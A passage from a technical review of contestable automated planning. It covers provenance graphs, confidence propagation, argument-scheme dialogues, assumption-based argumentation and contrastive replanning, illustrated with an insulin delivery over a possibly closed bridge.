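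*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) shows the same pattern with real software, using a fictional intelligence exercise. The example concerns the claim that a cargo vessel, the "Lady Ada", had been in the United States. The claim had three lines of support: the ship's own transponder, a news report and a Twitter post. Software had extracted the names from both texts. When the user excluded all self-reported data, the claim lost the transponder's support but kept that of the two texts. When the user also excluded name extraction, the claim lost all support. The claim was therefore less secure than it would have been with three independent lines of support, because a fault in the extraction software could remove two of the three.

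In the SHOP3 team's example, the plan can still get the picture of objective1 without the terrain map or without the aircraft, because it has another way to do so. Both ways involve taking a picture, however, so removing that class of action leaves the goal with no support. The program can also find what else a doubtful map has influenced by looking for every element with the map in any of its sets. A delivery service could use this to find tomorrow's deliveries that rely on the same map.

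When handling the resident's report this way, the dispatcher can't conclude from a loss of support that the goal has become impossible. If only the bridge plan is on record, the delivery seems to have no support once the map is removed, even though the van could take the highway and arrive by 11:50. The record also covers only what the planner put into the plan.

The other caution is that discrediting a source does not show that a fact is false. If a road authority's calendar also listed the bridge as open, it would still support that belief after the map was struck out, and the van would still reach the barrier. The resident's photograph contradicts the belief itself, so a dispatcher who trusts the photograph should strike out the belief and everything that depends on it.

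### Confidence

Someone who doubts a source can trust it less instead of striking it out. DIVE, the vocabulary the confidence values come from, stores each value as an appraisal by a particular person or program, so different agents can appraise the same element differently. If the delivery service gives the map 0.6, the clinic can record 0.2 beside it, and an auditor can see who assigned each value.

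The SHOP3 system passes these values along the graph. Where a step needs several inputs, SHOP3 takes the lowest of their values, and where there are alternatives, it takes the highest. The bridge route gets min(0.6, 0.95) = 0.6 and the highway route gets min(0.9, 0.95) = 0.9. When both routes are recorded, the delivery gets max(0.6, 0.9) = 0.9.

The minimum makes it easy to find the weakest input, but it hides how doubts accumulate. Suppose a step needs three facts, each with a 0.9 probability of being true. The minimum is 0.9. If the facts are independent, the probability that all three are true is

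0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If a plan depends on twenty independent facts, each with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them hold is about 0.12, while the minimum of their probabilities is still 0.9. The minimum equals the joint probability only when the facts are always all true or all false together, perhaps because they all come from one sensor. If it is unknown how three such facts are related, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

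The maximum has the opposite fault, because it adds nothing for a second line of support. If we read the confidence values in the example as independent probabilities, the results compare as follows.

| | Minimum and maximum | Independent probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge route | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| Highway route | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| At least one of the two | 0.9 | 0.95 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.912 |

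The values in the last row agree almost exactly, but only because the two faults happen to cancel. The calculation on the right also has to count the depot record only once, since both routes share it. Treating the routes as independent would give 0.938, which is too high. Environments help here by showing which sources the alternatives share.

A more serious problem for a challenger is that the 0.9 for the delivery reflects the better route, while the van is about to take the worse one. The higher value would be justified if the driver could switch routes at the barrier. But the highway leaves only 10 minutes to spare, so a van that must first return to the depot has to turn round within five minutes of leaving. A display should therefore show the confidence for the planner's chosen route as well as for the goal.

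Friedman and colleagues let users of the ship system choose the minimum, maximum or average confidence, and suggest Bayesian methods for cases where independent sources corroborate one another. This choice can determine the outcome of a challenge. Under a rule that medical deliveries need a confidence of at least 0.7, the bridge route fails on the minimum but passes on the average, which is 0.775. An organisation should choose and record a policy before the first dispute.

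### What the method can answer

Friedman and colleagues checked their method against questions from intelligence analysis and from the list that Fox and colleagues compiled for explainable planning. The table shows Friedman and colleagues' own assessment, applied to the delivery.

| Question | Can the method answer it? | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| How reliable is the information behind the plan? | Yes | The bridge route has a confidence of 0.6 |
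| Which sources, actors and assumptions does the plan need? | Yes | The map and the depot record, if the bridge is the only route |
| How far does a source influence the plan? | Yes | The map affects the drive and the delivery, but not the loading |
| Why is this step in the plan? | Yes | Loading leads to the delivery, and the stock at the depot makes it possible |
| Is this plan safer or cheaper than another? | Partly | Confidence values allow a comparison of risk, but not of fuel or driving time |
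| Does the plan need changing now? | Partly | Striking out the map shows whether another supported route remains |
| Why did the planner not do something else, or why could it not? | No | The record contains no actions outside the plan |

The "yes" for why a step is in the plan slightly overstates what the links show. They show what made the step possible and what it leads to, but not why the planner chose it over another step with the same result. For example, the clinic would learn only that the bridge leads to the clinic, which it probably already knew.

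This limit arises because the record includes the finished plan but omits the options the planner rejected. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a planner could also log its decision points and constraints. The log might then record that the highway method was applicable but ranked second because it takes 30 minutes longer. The clinic could dispute the reason for that particular choice, although Friedman and colleagues concede that the log would not answer every hypothetical question.

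There is little evidence that this approach helps people. The example plans were simple, and nobody tested whether users of the SHOP3 system found more faults or judged plans better. Friedman and colleagues named a user study of the underlying approach as an important next step. They also warned that the graphs are not necessarily explanations, only structures from which someone could build explanations. The display also cannot show a plan with hundreds of nodes intelligibly unless it summarises or filters the graph. Filtering would affect what people can challenge, because it would hide any element the software classified as unimportant.

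SIFT, the company where the team worked, went on to patent the approach in the US. The patent, *Machine Architecture for Computerized Plan Analysis with Provenance* (Friedman, Goldman and colleagues, 2022), is relevant to anyone who wants to build a similar product there. In a submission to the US government, SIFT (2022) described Project7, an experimental workspace in which people and programs analyse information together. The company regards Project7 as proof that interactive provenance displays can help people judge where information came from and how far to trust it, but this is a developer's account of its own product, not a controlled comparison.

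### Planned and executed steps

Using PROV for plans can also mislead later readers. W3C defines generation as the completed production of an entity. In the SHOP3 translation of the bridge plan, the drive appears as an activity that generated insulin at the clinic, even though it has only been planned. An auditor who later opened the file with ordinary PROV software could conclude that the insulin had been delivered. Friedman and colleagues define planned tasks as a special type of activity, which prevents this mistake if the reader's software recognises that type.

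A cleaner solution is to describe the plan and its execution separately and link them. W3C left open what a plan should contain, and *Augmenting PROV with Plans in P-PLAN* (Garijo Verdejo and Gil, 2012) filled this gap with a vocabulary for scientific workflows. In P-Plan, a plan consists of steps, with variables as their inputs and outputs. Ordinary PROV activities and entities then record the execution. The relation correspondsToStep links an activity to the step it carried out, and a similar relation links an entity to its variable.

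In *The P-Plan Ontology*, an activity corresponds to at most one step. A step may have many activities, because people can follow the same plan repeatedly, or none, for example after a failure. If the dispatcher cancels the bridge route after the van is loaded, the loading step has a matching activity and the bridge step has none, so the auditor can see both what the service intended and what it did. P-Plan also allows a step to stand for a whole plan, which suits hierarchical planning. "Deliver insulin" could be one step in the depot's plan for the day and link to a separate plan with steps for loading and driving.

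The separation also matters while a plan is running. Zaidins and colleagues divide tasks into executed, unexecuted and partially executed. If the resident calls just after loading, the delivery task is partially executed. A challenge can still change the route, but a challenge to the loading can only lead to a correction afterwards or to someone unloading the van.

P-Plan has no terms for the rules a plan should obey. In *Semantic Modelling of Plans and Execution Traces*, Markovic, Garijo and colleagues extended it into EP-Plan, a vocabulary for networks of connected devices, after workshops in which people asked who was collecting their data and why. EP-Plan can describe a plan's constraints, policies and objectives, which agents may carry out a step, and why an element was included. A record of what happened can then show whether an activity satisfied or violated a constraint. In one example,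 a constraint requires encryption when a temperature sensor uploads its readings, and the record marks the actual upload as satisfying it.

The delivery service could record its rule against using road data more than a day old as a constraint on the planning step, with its policy as the rationale. A simple query would then find every planning run that broke the rule. This makes some objections to how a plan was made almost mechanical to check, provided that someone entered the constraint and the age of the data correctly. Markovic and colleagues tried their queries on test data and left further evaluation for later. The *EP-Plan* specification (Markovic, Garijo and colleagues, 2019) describes a vocabulary for documenting systems, not for controlling them, so a service would still need a planner such as SHOP3 and a program to translate the planner's output.

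### Records across organisations

The planner's log covers only part of the bridge's history. Before the planner ran, a surveyor or road authority may have reported the bridge as open, a map company may have published the entry, and the delivery service may have copied it into a database. After the planner has chosen the route, a navigation app passes it on to the driver. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) argue for recording this whole chain, which they call the decision pipeline, including both what led to a decision and what follows from it. Their concern is accountability, and they observe that people usually lose sight of data once it moves from one organisation to another. They offer a proposal and a research agenda, and did not build or test a system.

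Such records can prevent bad plans as well as expose them. Singh and colleagues suggest using them to filter out data automatically once it passes an expiry date. A planner with that check would have rejected the three-day-old map entry. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) lists system configurations and business processes among the context worth recording. For the van, that would include the version of the rule that ranks routes by arrival time.

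If the record treats the map as a single source, removing the map removes every road on it, which may include the highway as well as the bridge. Recording each map entry separately, with its own date, would let the dispatcher remove only the faulty one, but it would also make the graph larger and give the software that maintains it more work. It seems sensible to record the finest detail only where errors are likely and people can correct them separately, as with road closures. Friedman and colleagues made a similar choice when they treated each run of a language-processing program as one activity instead of recording its inner workings.

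The way software captures provenance limits how detailed the record can be. Singh and colleagues distinguish disclosed provenance, which programmers build into an application, from observed provenance, which the operating system or platform collects from outside. SHOP3's log is disclosed provenance. It can link the map to a particular precondition, but it omits anything the programmers forgot to include. An operating system could record, without help from the planner's programmers, that the planner opened the map file, but it could not record which step needed the file. Such logs can also become enormous. Singh and colleagues expect most systems to need a combination, with people adding by hand what no software can observe, such as an employee's reasons.

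Missing and superfluous entries in the record both distort the results. If the map and the traffic sensor both draw on the same road database, but the record omits it, the two routes look independent even though one error could undermine both. If the record lists an input that a route never needed, removing that input appears to eliminate the route. Friedman and colleagues warn that incomplete or unsound logs can make their confidence and refutation methods unusable or misleading. They would admit a program to the shared system only if its logging is sound, complete and at the right level of detail.

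The delivery service is the obvious party to keep the planner's log, but it has a conflict of interest because it might be liable if the log shows that it ignored a newer map. The map company also has records, and reasons to keep them private. Singh and colleagues expect each organisation to store its own part, so an investigator would have to query several stores and reconcile the results. A contract could require the service and the map company to answer such queries and to keep their records for at least as long as a clinic may bring a challenge. Compression and summaries would save space, but the clinic could not use a summary that omits the date of the map entry.

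Singh and colleagues also call for secure logging and independent verification. A common technique is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one. If someone later changes the date of the map entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored with the next entry. The service could still recalculate the entire chain if it held the only copy, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as the clinic or an auditor. This reveals later changes, but not entries that were false when the service wrote them. To detect those, an investigator has to compare the log with someone else's records, such as the map company's.

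A full record would contain much that the service should not publish. The 12:00 deadline may come from a patient's treatment schedule, the driver's movements are personal data, and the resident may not want the service to pass on a name and telephone number. Singh and colleagues note that provenance data can be sensitive and carry legal obligations, and suggest giving regulators more access than others. End users may only want to know which organisations were involved.

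A challenger most needs the structure of the dependencies and enough information about each source to judge it. The service could tell the clinic that the route depends on a map entry of a certain date and the deadline on a confidential medical record, without disclosing the record. It should show where it has withheld a source, because a hidden source that belongs to every set in an environment may be the most important one to check. If the clinic doubts the deadline, an inspector with access to the medical record can check it on the clinic's behalf. But even the structure can reveal private information. A link from the deadline to a diabetes ward reveals something about the patient, and if the clinic has few patients, it may be enough to identify one.

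## Turning a plan into arguments

The clinic can learn from a good provenance record that the bridge plan depends on a three-day-old map. The record does not contain the reasoning from the map to the conclusion that the insulin will arrive, and an objection has to target a step in that reasoning. Two methods make the reasoning explicit. Mahesar and Parsons take a finished plan and build arguments for it that a user can question. Fan (2018), in *On Generating Explainable Plans with Assumption-based Argumentation*, translates the planning problem into arguments, so that a program finds a plan and its defence in one computation.

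### Four schemes for a finished plan

An argument scheme is a template for a type of argument, with premises and a conclusion. Each scheme comes with standard questions, called critical questions, that test its premises. Mahesar and Parsons define four schemes for plans. In the table, a is an action, g a goal, S the state before the action and S′ the state after it.

| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion |
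|---|---|---|
| Action | The preconditions of a hold in S | It is possible to execute a in S |
| State | Executing a in S produces S′ | S′ is true |
| Goal | Executing a in S produces S′, and g holds in S′ | a achieves g |
| Plan summary | The actions lead step by step from the initial state to the goal state; all goals hold there; the sequence achieves all goals | The plan solves the planning problem |

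They demonstrate the schemes on the blocks world, a standard toy problem in planning. Block A stands on B, B stands on C, and C stands on the table. The goal is to have C on A, with B beside them on the table. The action Unstack(X, Y) takes X off Y and puts it on the table. It requires X to be on Y and clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. The action Stack(X, Y) puts X on Y. It requires X to be on the table and both blocks to be clear. The plan has three steps.

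| State | What is true | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A is on B, B is on C, C is on the table; A is clear | Unstack(A, B) |
| S2 | B is on C, A and C are on the table; A and B are clear | Unstack(B, C) |
| S3 | All three blocks are on the table and clear | Stack(C, A) |
| S4 | C is on A, A and B are on the table; B and C are clear | None |

The plan summary argument consists of the whole table, in order, and the claim that the goals hold in S4. Each of the other schemes covers a small part of the table. The action argument for Stack(C, A) is based on S3, where block C is on the table and both C and A are clear. The state argument for S3 applies the effects of Unstack(B, C) to S2, so B is no longer on C but on the table, and C is clear. The goal argument for "C is on A" is based on Stack(C, A), which turns S3 into S4.

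A goal argument shows that an action achieves a goal, but it doesn't show that the goal still holds at the end of the plan. For example, Unstack(B, C) achieves the goal that C is clear, and the argument for this would still be correct if a later step put another block on C. The plan summary catches such a mistake because it checks the goals again in the final state.

### Questioning the plan

The user can ask four critical questions, and each has one type of answer.

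| Question | When the user may ask it | The planner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CQ1: Can this plan be a solution? | At the start, once the plan is on the table | Plan summary |
| CQ2: Is it possible to execute action a? | After a plan summary, state or goal argument | Action argument |
| CQ3: Is it possible to have state S? | After a plan summary, action or goal argument | State argument |
| CQ4: Is it possible to achieve goal g? | After a plan summary | Goal argument |

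The user and the planner take turns, making one move each. The user may question any earlier argument, not just the latest one, but may not repeat a question about the same element of the plan.

Suppose the user asks whether the last step, Stack(C, A), is possible. The planner gives the action argument, which relies on S3. The user asks how S3 can come about, and the planner cites Unstack(B, C). The user then asks whether that action is possible, and the planner replies that block B is on C and clear in S2. Asking the same two questions about S2 leads back to Unstack(A, B), which is possible because A is on B and clear in S1. The questioning stops at S1 because the state scheme does not apply to the initial state. Mahesar and Parsons assume, in a footnote, that the user knows the initial state is true.

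The method must exempt the initial state from users' questions. The planner explains a state by naming the action that produced it, and no action in the plan produced the initial state. A question about it would go unanswered, and because an unanswered question counts against the plan, a user could defeat any plan with that one question.

A dialogue can end in three ways. If the planner cannot build an argument because one of its premises is false, the plan is invalid and the explanation is unacceptable. If the user has asked every possible question and received an answer each time, the plan is valid and the explanation is acceptable. If the user stops asking before then, the explanation is acceptable, but the dialogue does not establish whether the plan is valid. Mahesar and Parsons' sample dialogue ends in this third way, with the user stopping after asking CQ1 and then whether Unstack(A,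 B) is possible.

To conclude that the blocks plan is valid, a user must ask 12 questions: one about the plan, three about its actions, three about the states after the initial one, and five about the goals (in the published example, each of the five statements true in S4 is a goal). A plan with 100 steps and five goals would take 206 questions. A program can easily ask them all, but few people would, so the order of the questions matters. *Strategies for question selection in argumentative dialogues about plans*, a 2013 article by Medellin-Gasque and colleagues, deals with this problem for software agents that have to agree on a plan and face many critical questions.

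### Why a valid plan wins

Mahesar and Parsons connect the dialogue with Dung's theory by treating the critical questions as arguments too. A question attacks the argument whose premise it tests, and the planner's answer attacks the question. They show that the plan summary argument belongs to the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments, if and only if the plan is valid.

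In the blocks plan, only a question about S1 could attack the action argument for Unstack(A, B), and the rules exclude that question. The action argument therefore has no attacker and enters the grounded extension immediately. It defeats the question of whether Unstack(A, B) is possible, so the state argument for S2 also enters the extension. That state argument defends the action argument for Unstack(B, C), and the remaining arguments are accepted in plan order, ending with the summary.

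If the plan leaves out Unstack(B, C), block B is still on top of C in S2, so C is not clear and nobody can build an action argument for Stack(C, A). The question about that action then has no answer, which keeps the summary out of the grounded extension.

However, a user might not find out that block B was the problem. The plan summary for the shortened plan also has a false premise, since the actions do not lead to the goal state. Under a strict reading of the rules, the planner cannot answer even CQ1, and the dialogue ends after one question with a verdict but no explanation. The published algorithms do not resolve this, because they choose the argument type from the question type and never test a premise. They only assume that the planner returns nothing when it cannot build an argument. A developer would have to add the test, perhaps with a plan validator such as VAL, and should show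 the user which precondition failed. Mahesar and Parsons also left the automatic extraction of arguments from a planning model to future work.

Because a plan is accepted exactly when it is valid, a completed dialogue can never contradict a correct validator. Its benefit is that users can follow the reasoning and focus on the part they doubt.

### The closed bridge survives every question

Suppose the clinic puts these questions to the delivery planner after the resident has phoned about the barrier. The clinic first asks whether the van can drive over the bridge. According to the planner, it can, because after loading, the van is at the depot with the insulin on board and the bridge is open. The clinic then asks whether that state is possible. It is, because loading moves the insulin onto the van, advances the clock and does not change the bridge. Loading is possible because the van and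 the insulin are both at the depot in the initial state.

The disputed fact is also in the initial state, where the clinic is not allowed to challenge it. The clinic can still ask whether the final state is possible and whether the plan achieves the goal, which makes six questions including CQ1. The planner answers all six, so the plan is judged valid and the explanation acceptable, even though the barrier is still across the road.

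This result assumes a rational user, whom Mahesar and Parsons define as someone who accepts whatever is in the grounded extension and holds true only the facts in the planning model. The resident does not fit this definition because, having looked at the bridge, they hold true a fact that is not in the model. Traditional planning makes the same kind of assumption about the planner's own knowledge, and Medellin-Gasque and colleagues observe that it rarely holds when several agents are involved.

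Dung's theory does not impose this limit. In it, we can add an argument R, "the bridge is closed", that attacks the action argument for the drive. If nothing attacks R, it enters the grounded extension and defeats the argument for the drive. The question of whether the drive is possible then has no undefeated answer, so the plan summary is no longer accepted. The user cannot raise R in the dialogue because the only permitted moves are four questions about what follows from the model. A contestable planner would need at least a fifth question, about why the model includes a given initial fact. The provenance record could then show that the fact came from a three-day-old map with a confidence of 0.6.

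Neither of the other versions of this work closes the gap. The earlier one, *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020), has an action scheme with a stronger conclusion, that one should execute the action. The scheme requires a goal to hold in the next state. That works for Unstack(A, B), which immediately achieves the goal of having A on the table, but it fails for loading the van, which does not yet bring insulin to the clinic. The 2021 scheme concludes only that the action is possible, so it fits every step of a valid plan, but it no longer gives a reason to take the step.

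The 2020 version also has a scheme for simultaneous actions. The preconditions of all the actions must hold at the start, and no action may destroy the preconditions of another. For example, two vans could not load at the same time at a depot with a single bay, because one would occupy the bay the other needs. The 2021 paper omits this scheme and lists partial-order and temporal planning as future work. The journal version is *Argument Schemes and a Dialogue System for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2023). Its abstract lists the same components as the 2021 paper (the schemes, the critical questions and the dialogue system) and does not mention a test with users or a way to dispute the planning model.

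### Tools that let the user add facts

Older work at the University of Aberdeen did let users correct the system. *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation* (Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues, 2014) presents a demonstration tool for plans that people and software carry out together. Someone prepares the plan beforehand as a workflow with choice points. At each one, the tool uses a set of rules, some of which allow exceptions, to build arguments for and against the options, and selects an action.

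The example is a drone that has to photograph an area and would normally return to its base. After taking the photographs, it reports that it will fly to airfield B. The operator asks why it rejected the base, and the tool replies that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. The drone cannot land at airfield A because visibility is too low for a visual landing and it detected no instrument landing system for an automated one. The tool translates its rules into simple English, but the operator had to type symbolic names such as "alpA" because the tool could not yet interpret English.

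These answers deal with rejected alternatives, which the four schemes leave out. They also show the operator which facts to check. Caminada and colleagues want people to be able to add information the drone lacks, such as that the fog over airfield A has just lifted, and trigger replanning. In 2014 they were still extending the tool from explaining existing plans to creating and revising them. By 2020, users of the Aberdeen prototype could assert or delete facts during a dialogue. The system then worked out whether any of its actions had to change, and the dialogue could start again.

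This suits a trained operator whom everyone trusts. A delivery service could hardly let any caller delete a bridge from its map, so it would need a way to check the caller's reasons. Another problem with the Aberdeen dialogues was that users could not ask the system to justify the priorities between rules. These priorities determined which argument won, but they were not arguments themselves.

A more recent framework, *DR-HAI* (2024), allows for the planner and the user to hold different beliefs. They exchange arguments over several rounds to resolve the differences, and the system does not have to be given the user's beliefs in advance. The dialogue is formally guaranteed to end, and to succeed under specified conditions.

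### Planning by argument

Fan uses assumption-based argumentation (ABA), in which every argument is a deduction from assumptions using rules. Each assumption has one or more contraries, and one argument attacks another by proving a contrary of an assumption the other uses, so an argument that uses no assumptions cannot be attacked.

The translation assumes that any action is possible unless one of its preconditions fails or another action takes place at the same step. It also assumes that every precondition fails unless somebody can prove that it holds, so the burden of proof lies with whoever defends the plan.

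The number of steps has to be fixed in advance. Each statement that can change gets a step number, so on(d1, d2, 0) means that d1 is on d2 at step 0. Statements that never change have no number.

Fan's example is the Tower of Hanoi with three rods and two discs, a small one (d1) and a large one (d2). At the start, d1 is on d2 and d2 is on rod r1. The aim is to move the tower to r3 without putting a disc on a smaller one. The action move(D, A, B, K) moves disc D from A to B at step K. It requires that D is smaller than B (every disc counts as smaller than a rod), that D is on A, and that both D and B are clear. A rod is clear if it has no disc on it. The solution takes three moves.

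| Step | Discs | Clear | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d1 on d2, d2 on r1 | d1, r2, r3 | move(d1, d2, r2, 0) |
| 1 | d1 on r2, d2 on r1 | d1, d2, r3 | move(d2, r1, r3, 1) |
| 2 | d1 on r2, d2 on r3 | d1, d2, r1 | move(d1, r2, d2, 2) |
| 3 | d1 on d2, d2 on r3 | d1, r1, r2 | None |

(Some listings in the paper have d2 starting on d1, which is a misprint. The table follows the original description of the puzzle.)

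The main rules, slightly simplified, look like this. The conclusion is on the left of the arrow and the premises are on the right. A rule with nothing on the right is a fact.

goal ← on(d1, d2, 3), on(d2, r3, 3)

on(D, B, K+1) ← move(D, A, B, K)

hasAct(K) ← move(D, A, B, K)

on(D, A, K+1) ← on(D, A, K), hasAct(K), df(on, D, A, K+1)

smaller(d1, d2) ←

on(d2, r1, 0) ←

Under the second rule, a disc that moves to B is on B at the next step. The third records that some action took place at step K. Under the fourth, a disc stays where it is from one step to the next if an action took place and the default assumption df holds. Similar rules cover which discs and rods are clear, and which statements a move makes false.

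| Assumption | Its contraries |
|---|---|
| move(D, A, B, K) | Any other move at step K; not_smaller(D, B); not_on(D, A, K); not_clear(D, K); not_clear(B, K) |
| not_on(D, A, K), and likewise for the other preconditions | on(D, A, K) |
| df(on, D, A, K) | ¬on(D, A, K) |

The argument for the goal needs three assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that the assumptions on the left, together with the rules, prove the statement on the right.

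{move(d1, r2, d2, 2), move(d2, r1, r3, 1), df(on, d2, r3, 3)} ⊢ goal

The last move puts d1 on d2. The middle move puts d2 on r3, and the default keeps it there while d1 moves. The opening move is missing, although the plan cannot work without it. It appears only in replies to attacks on the other two moves. For example, someone may attack the middle move by claiming that d2 is not clear at step 1, and the reply is that the opening move took d1 off d2. The opening move also helps to defend the last move.

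| Attack on move(d1, r2, d2, 2) | Reply |
|---|---|
| not_smaller(d1, d2) | d1 is smaller than d2, as a fact of the puzzle |
| not_on(d1, r2, 2) | The opening move put d1 on r2, and it stayed there |
| not_clear(d1, 2) | d1 was clear at the start and stayed clear |
| not_clear(d2, 2) | The opening move cleared d2, and it stayed clear |
| Some other move at step 2 | move(d1, r2, d2, 2), which excludes the other move in turn |

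In full, the reply to not_on(d1, r2, 2) is

{move(d1, d2, r2, 0), move(d2, r1, r3, 1), df(on, d1, r2, 2)} ⊢ on(d1, r2, 2)

The middle move is included here only because the rule for carrying facts forward requires an action at step 1. The opening move has its own attackers, but its preconditions are all facts of the initial state or of the puzzle, so the replies to those attackers use no further moves.

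### Dispute trees

A dispute tree organises these attacks and replies as a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The root is the proponent's argument for the goal. Each of the proponent's arguments has a branch for every argument that attacks it, and each of the opponent's arguments has at most one reply. The proponent succeeds if every attack has a reply and no reply attacks an assumption that the proponent relies on. The plan consists of the moves that the proponent assumed, arranged in order.

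Some branches never end because a rival move and the planned move can keep attacking each other. Software that builds these trees has to detect the repetition and stop.

Fan's main result is that the translation is sound, meaning every successful defence of the goal yields a plan that solves the problem, and complete, meaning every solution has such a defence. A defence succeeds if its arguments form a related admissible set, which is an admissible set where every argument helps to defend the goal, directly or through other arguments. Requiring every argument to help defend the goal keeps irrelevant arguments out of the explanation. The paper only sketches the proofs.

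Completeness holds only for plans of the chosen length. With a limit of two steps, the program would find no way to move the tower, although three are enough. A limit that is too high also causes trouble, because facts carry forward only if an action takes place. If the delivery service allowed three steps for loading and driving, the insulin's arrival at the clinic would not carry over to the last step. The modeller has to try several lengths or add a waiting action.

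Mahesar and Parsons count a plan as valid if it belongs to the grounded extension, whereas here an accepted plan only has to belong to an admissible set. At step 0 of the puzzle, d1 can legally go to r2 or r3. These two moves attack each other, as in Dung's Nixon example, so the grounded extension contains neither. An admissible set only has to be a position that someone can defend, so a problem with several solutions has several such sets, and the bridge plan and the highway plan would each have one.

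### Finding the failed precondition

When a plan does not work, the dispute tree shows where it fails. Suppose someone proposes to move d1 to r3 and then put the large disc, d2, on top of it. The argument for that outcome assumes move(d2, r1, d1, 1). The opponent attacks this move in five ways: with rival moves, and with the claims that d2 is not on r1, that d2 is not clear, that d1 is not clear, and that d2 is not smaller than d1. The proponent can answer the first four. The last attack stands because nothing in the rules proves smaller(d2, d1), and this unmet precondition explains why the plan fails.

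For two actions at the same step, the method likewise gives one as the reason the other cannot take place. This is a better starting point for a challenge than a verdict of invalidity alone. If the planner rejected the highway because of a missing precondition, the clinic would see which precondition was missing and could dispute it.

### How the rules multiply

The rules above contain variables. Before a program can compute with them in the way the formal definitions require, it has to replace each rule by all its instances, one for every combination of objects and steps. With d discs, r rods and K steps, the number of possible moves is

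d × (d + r)² × K

because each disc could move from any disc or rod to any other, at any step. The following counts apply this formula to towers on three rods. They include absurd combinations, such as moving a disc onto itself, and all the rules of Fan's translation, which has six for each move.

| Discs | Moves in the shortest plan | Possible moves | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 150 | 958 |
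| 3 | 7 | 756 | 4,723 |
| 5 | 31 | 9,920 | 61,042 |
| 8 | 255 | 246,840 | 1,506,349 |

The number of attacks grows even faster. Every possible move at a step attacks every other move at that step, so there are 2,450 attacks per step for two discs and 936,056 for eight. A sensible program would discard absurd moves early and build arguments only when needed, but a larger problem would still produce far more instances. The paper reports no running times, so it is unclear how large a problem the method can handle.

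Mahesar and Parsons avoid this growth because their arguments cover only the actions and states in one finished plan. The plan for eight discs has 255 actions, 255 states after the initial one and eight goals. Each of these has one question, and CQ1 adds one more, so there are 519 questions and 519 answers.

### Letting an outside fact into the rules

A false fact is as safe in Fan's translation as it is in the dialogue. The map entry becomes the rule

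open(bridge, 0) ←

which needs no assumption and so offers nothing to attack. The opponent may claim that the bridge is not open at step 1, when the van wants to cross. The proponent replies that it was open at step 0 and that loading the van did not close it.

The repair is small, though it goes beyond the published translation. The modeller can make the fact depend on an assumption that the map is right, and name a report of a closure as the contrary of that assumption:

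open(bridge, 0) ← map_right

contrary of map_right: reported_closed

Until a report arrives, the bridge plan succeeds as before. When the service accepts the resident's report, it adds the rule "reported_closed ←". The opponent can now attack the assumption map_right, and the proponent has no reply, so the defence of the bridge plan fails. The highway plan does not depend on map_right, so the same program still finds a defence for the goal that uses the highway.

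As written, the report automatically overrides the map. A fairer version would give the report assumptions that the map company could contest, such as that the resident was looking at the right bridge. The provenance record would help decide which facts should have assumptions. Attaching one to every fact would lead to endless disputes, but the map's age is a good reason to attach one here.

### Choosing a construction

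| | Schemes of Mahesar and Parsons | Translation by Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Any classical planner that outputs a sequence of actions | The argumentation program does the planning |
| Size for the eight-disc tower | 519 questions and 519 answers | About 1.5 million rules |
| What people read | Short statements about actions, states and goals | A tree with a branch for every possible attack |
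| If a precondition fails | Possibly only a verdict that the plan is invalid | The failed precondition |
| Outside facts | A new type of question and answer | A new assumption and its contrary |

An organisation that already has a planner would do better to start with the schemes, because it can keep the planner and add explanations afterwards. A service that uses SHOP3, for example, could apply the schemes to the finished sequence of actions. They would then cover loading and driving, but not the HTN methods that limited the planner to two routes. ABA is better for small problems in which people are likely to contest the facts, because every assumption is explicit and a program can work out the consequences of defeating it.

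The service could also combine the two methods, using the schemes to answer everyday questions about a large plan and translating only the disputed part into ABA. For the delivery, that part has two steps and three actions (loading, the bridge and the highway), which gives six action assumptions. Nobody has tested this combination, and neither paper tested its own method with users.

Only Fan's translation includes rival actions, and they reveal that neither method explains why one valid plan is better than another. Fan suggests that the explanations partly answer the question "Why didn't you do something else?" from the list by Fox and colleagues, because something else would not be valid. That answer works for putting a large disc on a small one. But if the bridge is open, the highway plan is as valid as the bridge plan. The highway and the bridge attack each other in the dispute tree,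 and the planner can defend either. Fan leaves the comparison of valid plans for future work, but a clinic that preferred the more reliable road would ask for it.

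## Challenging the choice of goals, rules and alternatives

Someone who objects to a valid plan has to appeal to something other than validity, such as a better alternative or a rule that the planner ignored.

Suppose the bridge is open after all, but a local rule bars vans from the residential street beside it before noon. The planning model does not contain this rule. A van that leaves the depot at 10:40 and reaches the clinic at 11:20 has to use the street before noon, so the bridge plan is valid under the model but breaks the rule. A resident of the street complains.

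### Asking for a different plan

A practical response is to plan again with the rule in force and see what changes. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) developed a general method for this in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. The user asks a contrastive question of the form "Why A rather than B?" A program translates B into a constraint, adds it to the planning model and runs the planner again. The user compares the two plans and can then accept one, add a further constraint, or go back and try a different constraint.

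The method covers seven types of question, which Krarup and colleagues derived from a small user study. A user can ask why the plan leaves out an action, why it includes one, or why it does not use a different action at a certain point. The remaining types concern the order and timing of actions. Each type has its own compilation, a procedure for writing the constraint into the model as ordinary actions, facts and goals, so that an unmodified planner can solve the new problem.

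The main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets between six shelves. A robot must set up a shelf before anyone can put a pallet on it, and two robots cannot be at the same shelf at once. In the original plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1. Jerry brings pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1. The plan takes 20.003 time units. Since Tom passes shelf 6 early, a user might ask why Tom does not load pallet 2.

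To force this action into the plan, the compilation introduces a statement has_done(robot, pallet, shelf), which is false at the start. It replaces the loading action o with a copy o′ that has the same preconditions and effects but also makes has_done true for the robot, pallet and shelf in question:

add(o′) = add(o) ∪ {has_done(robot, pallet, shelf)}

It then extends the goals G:

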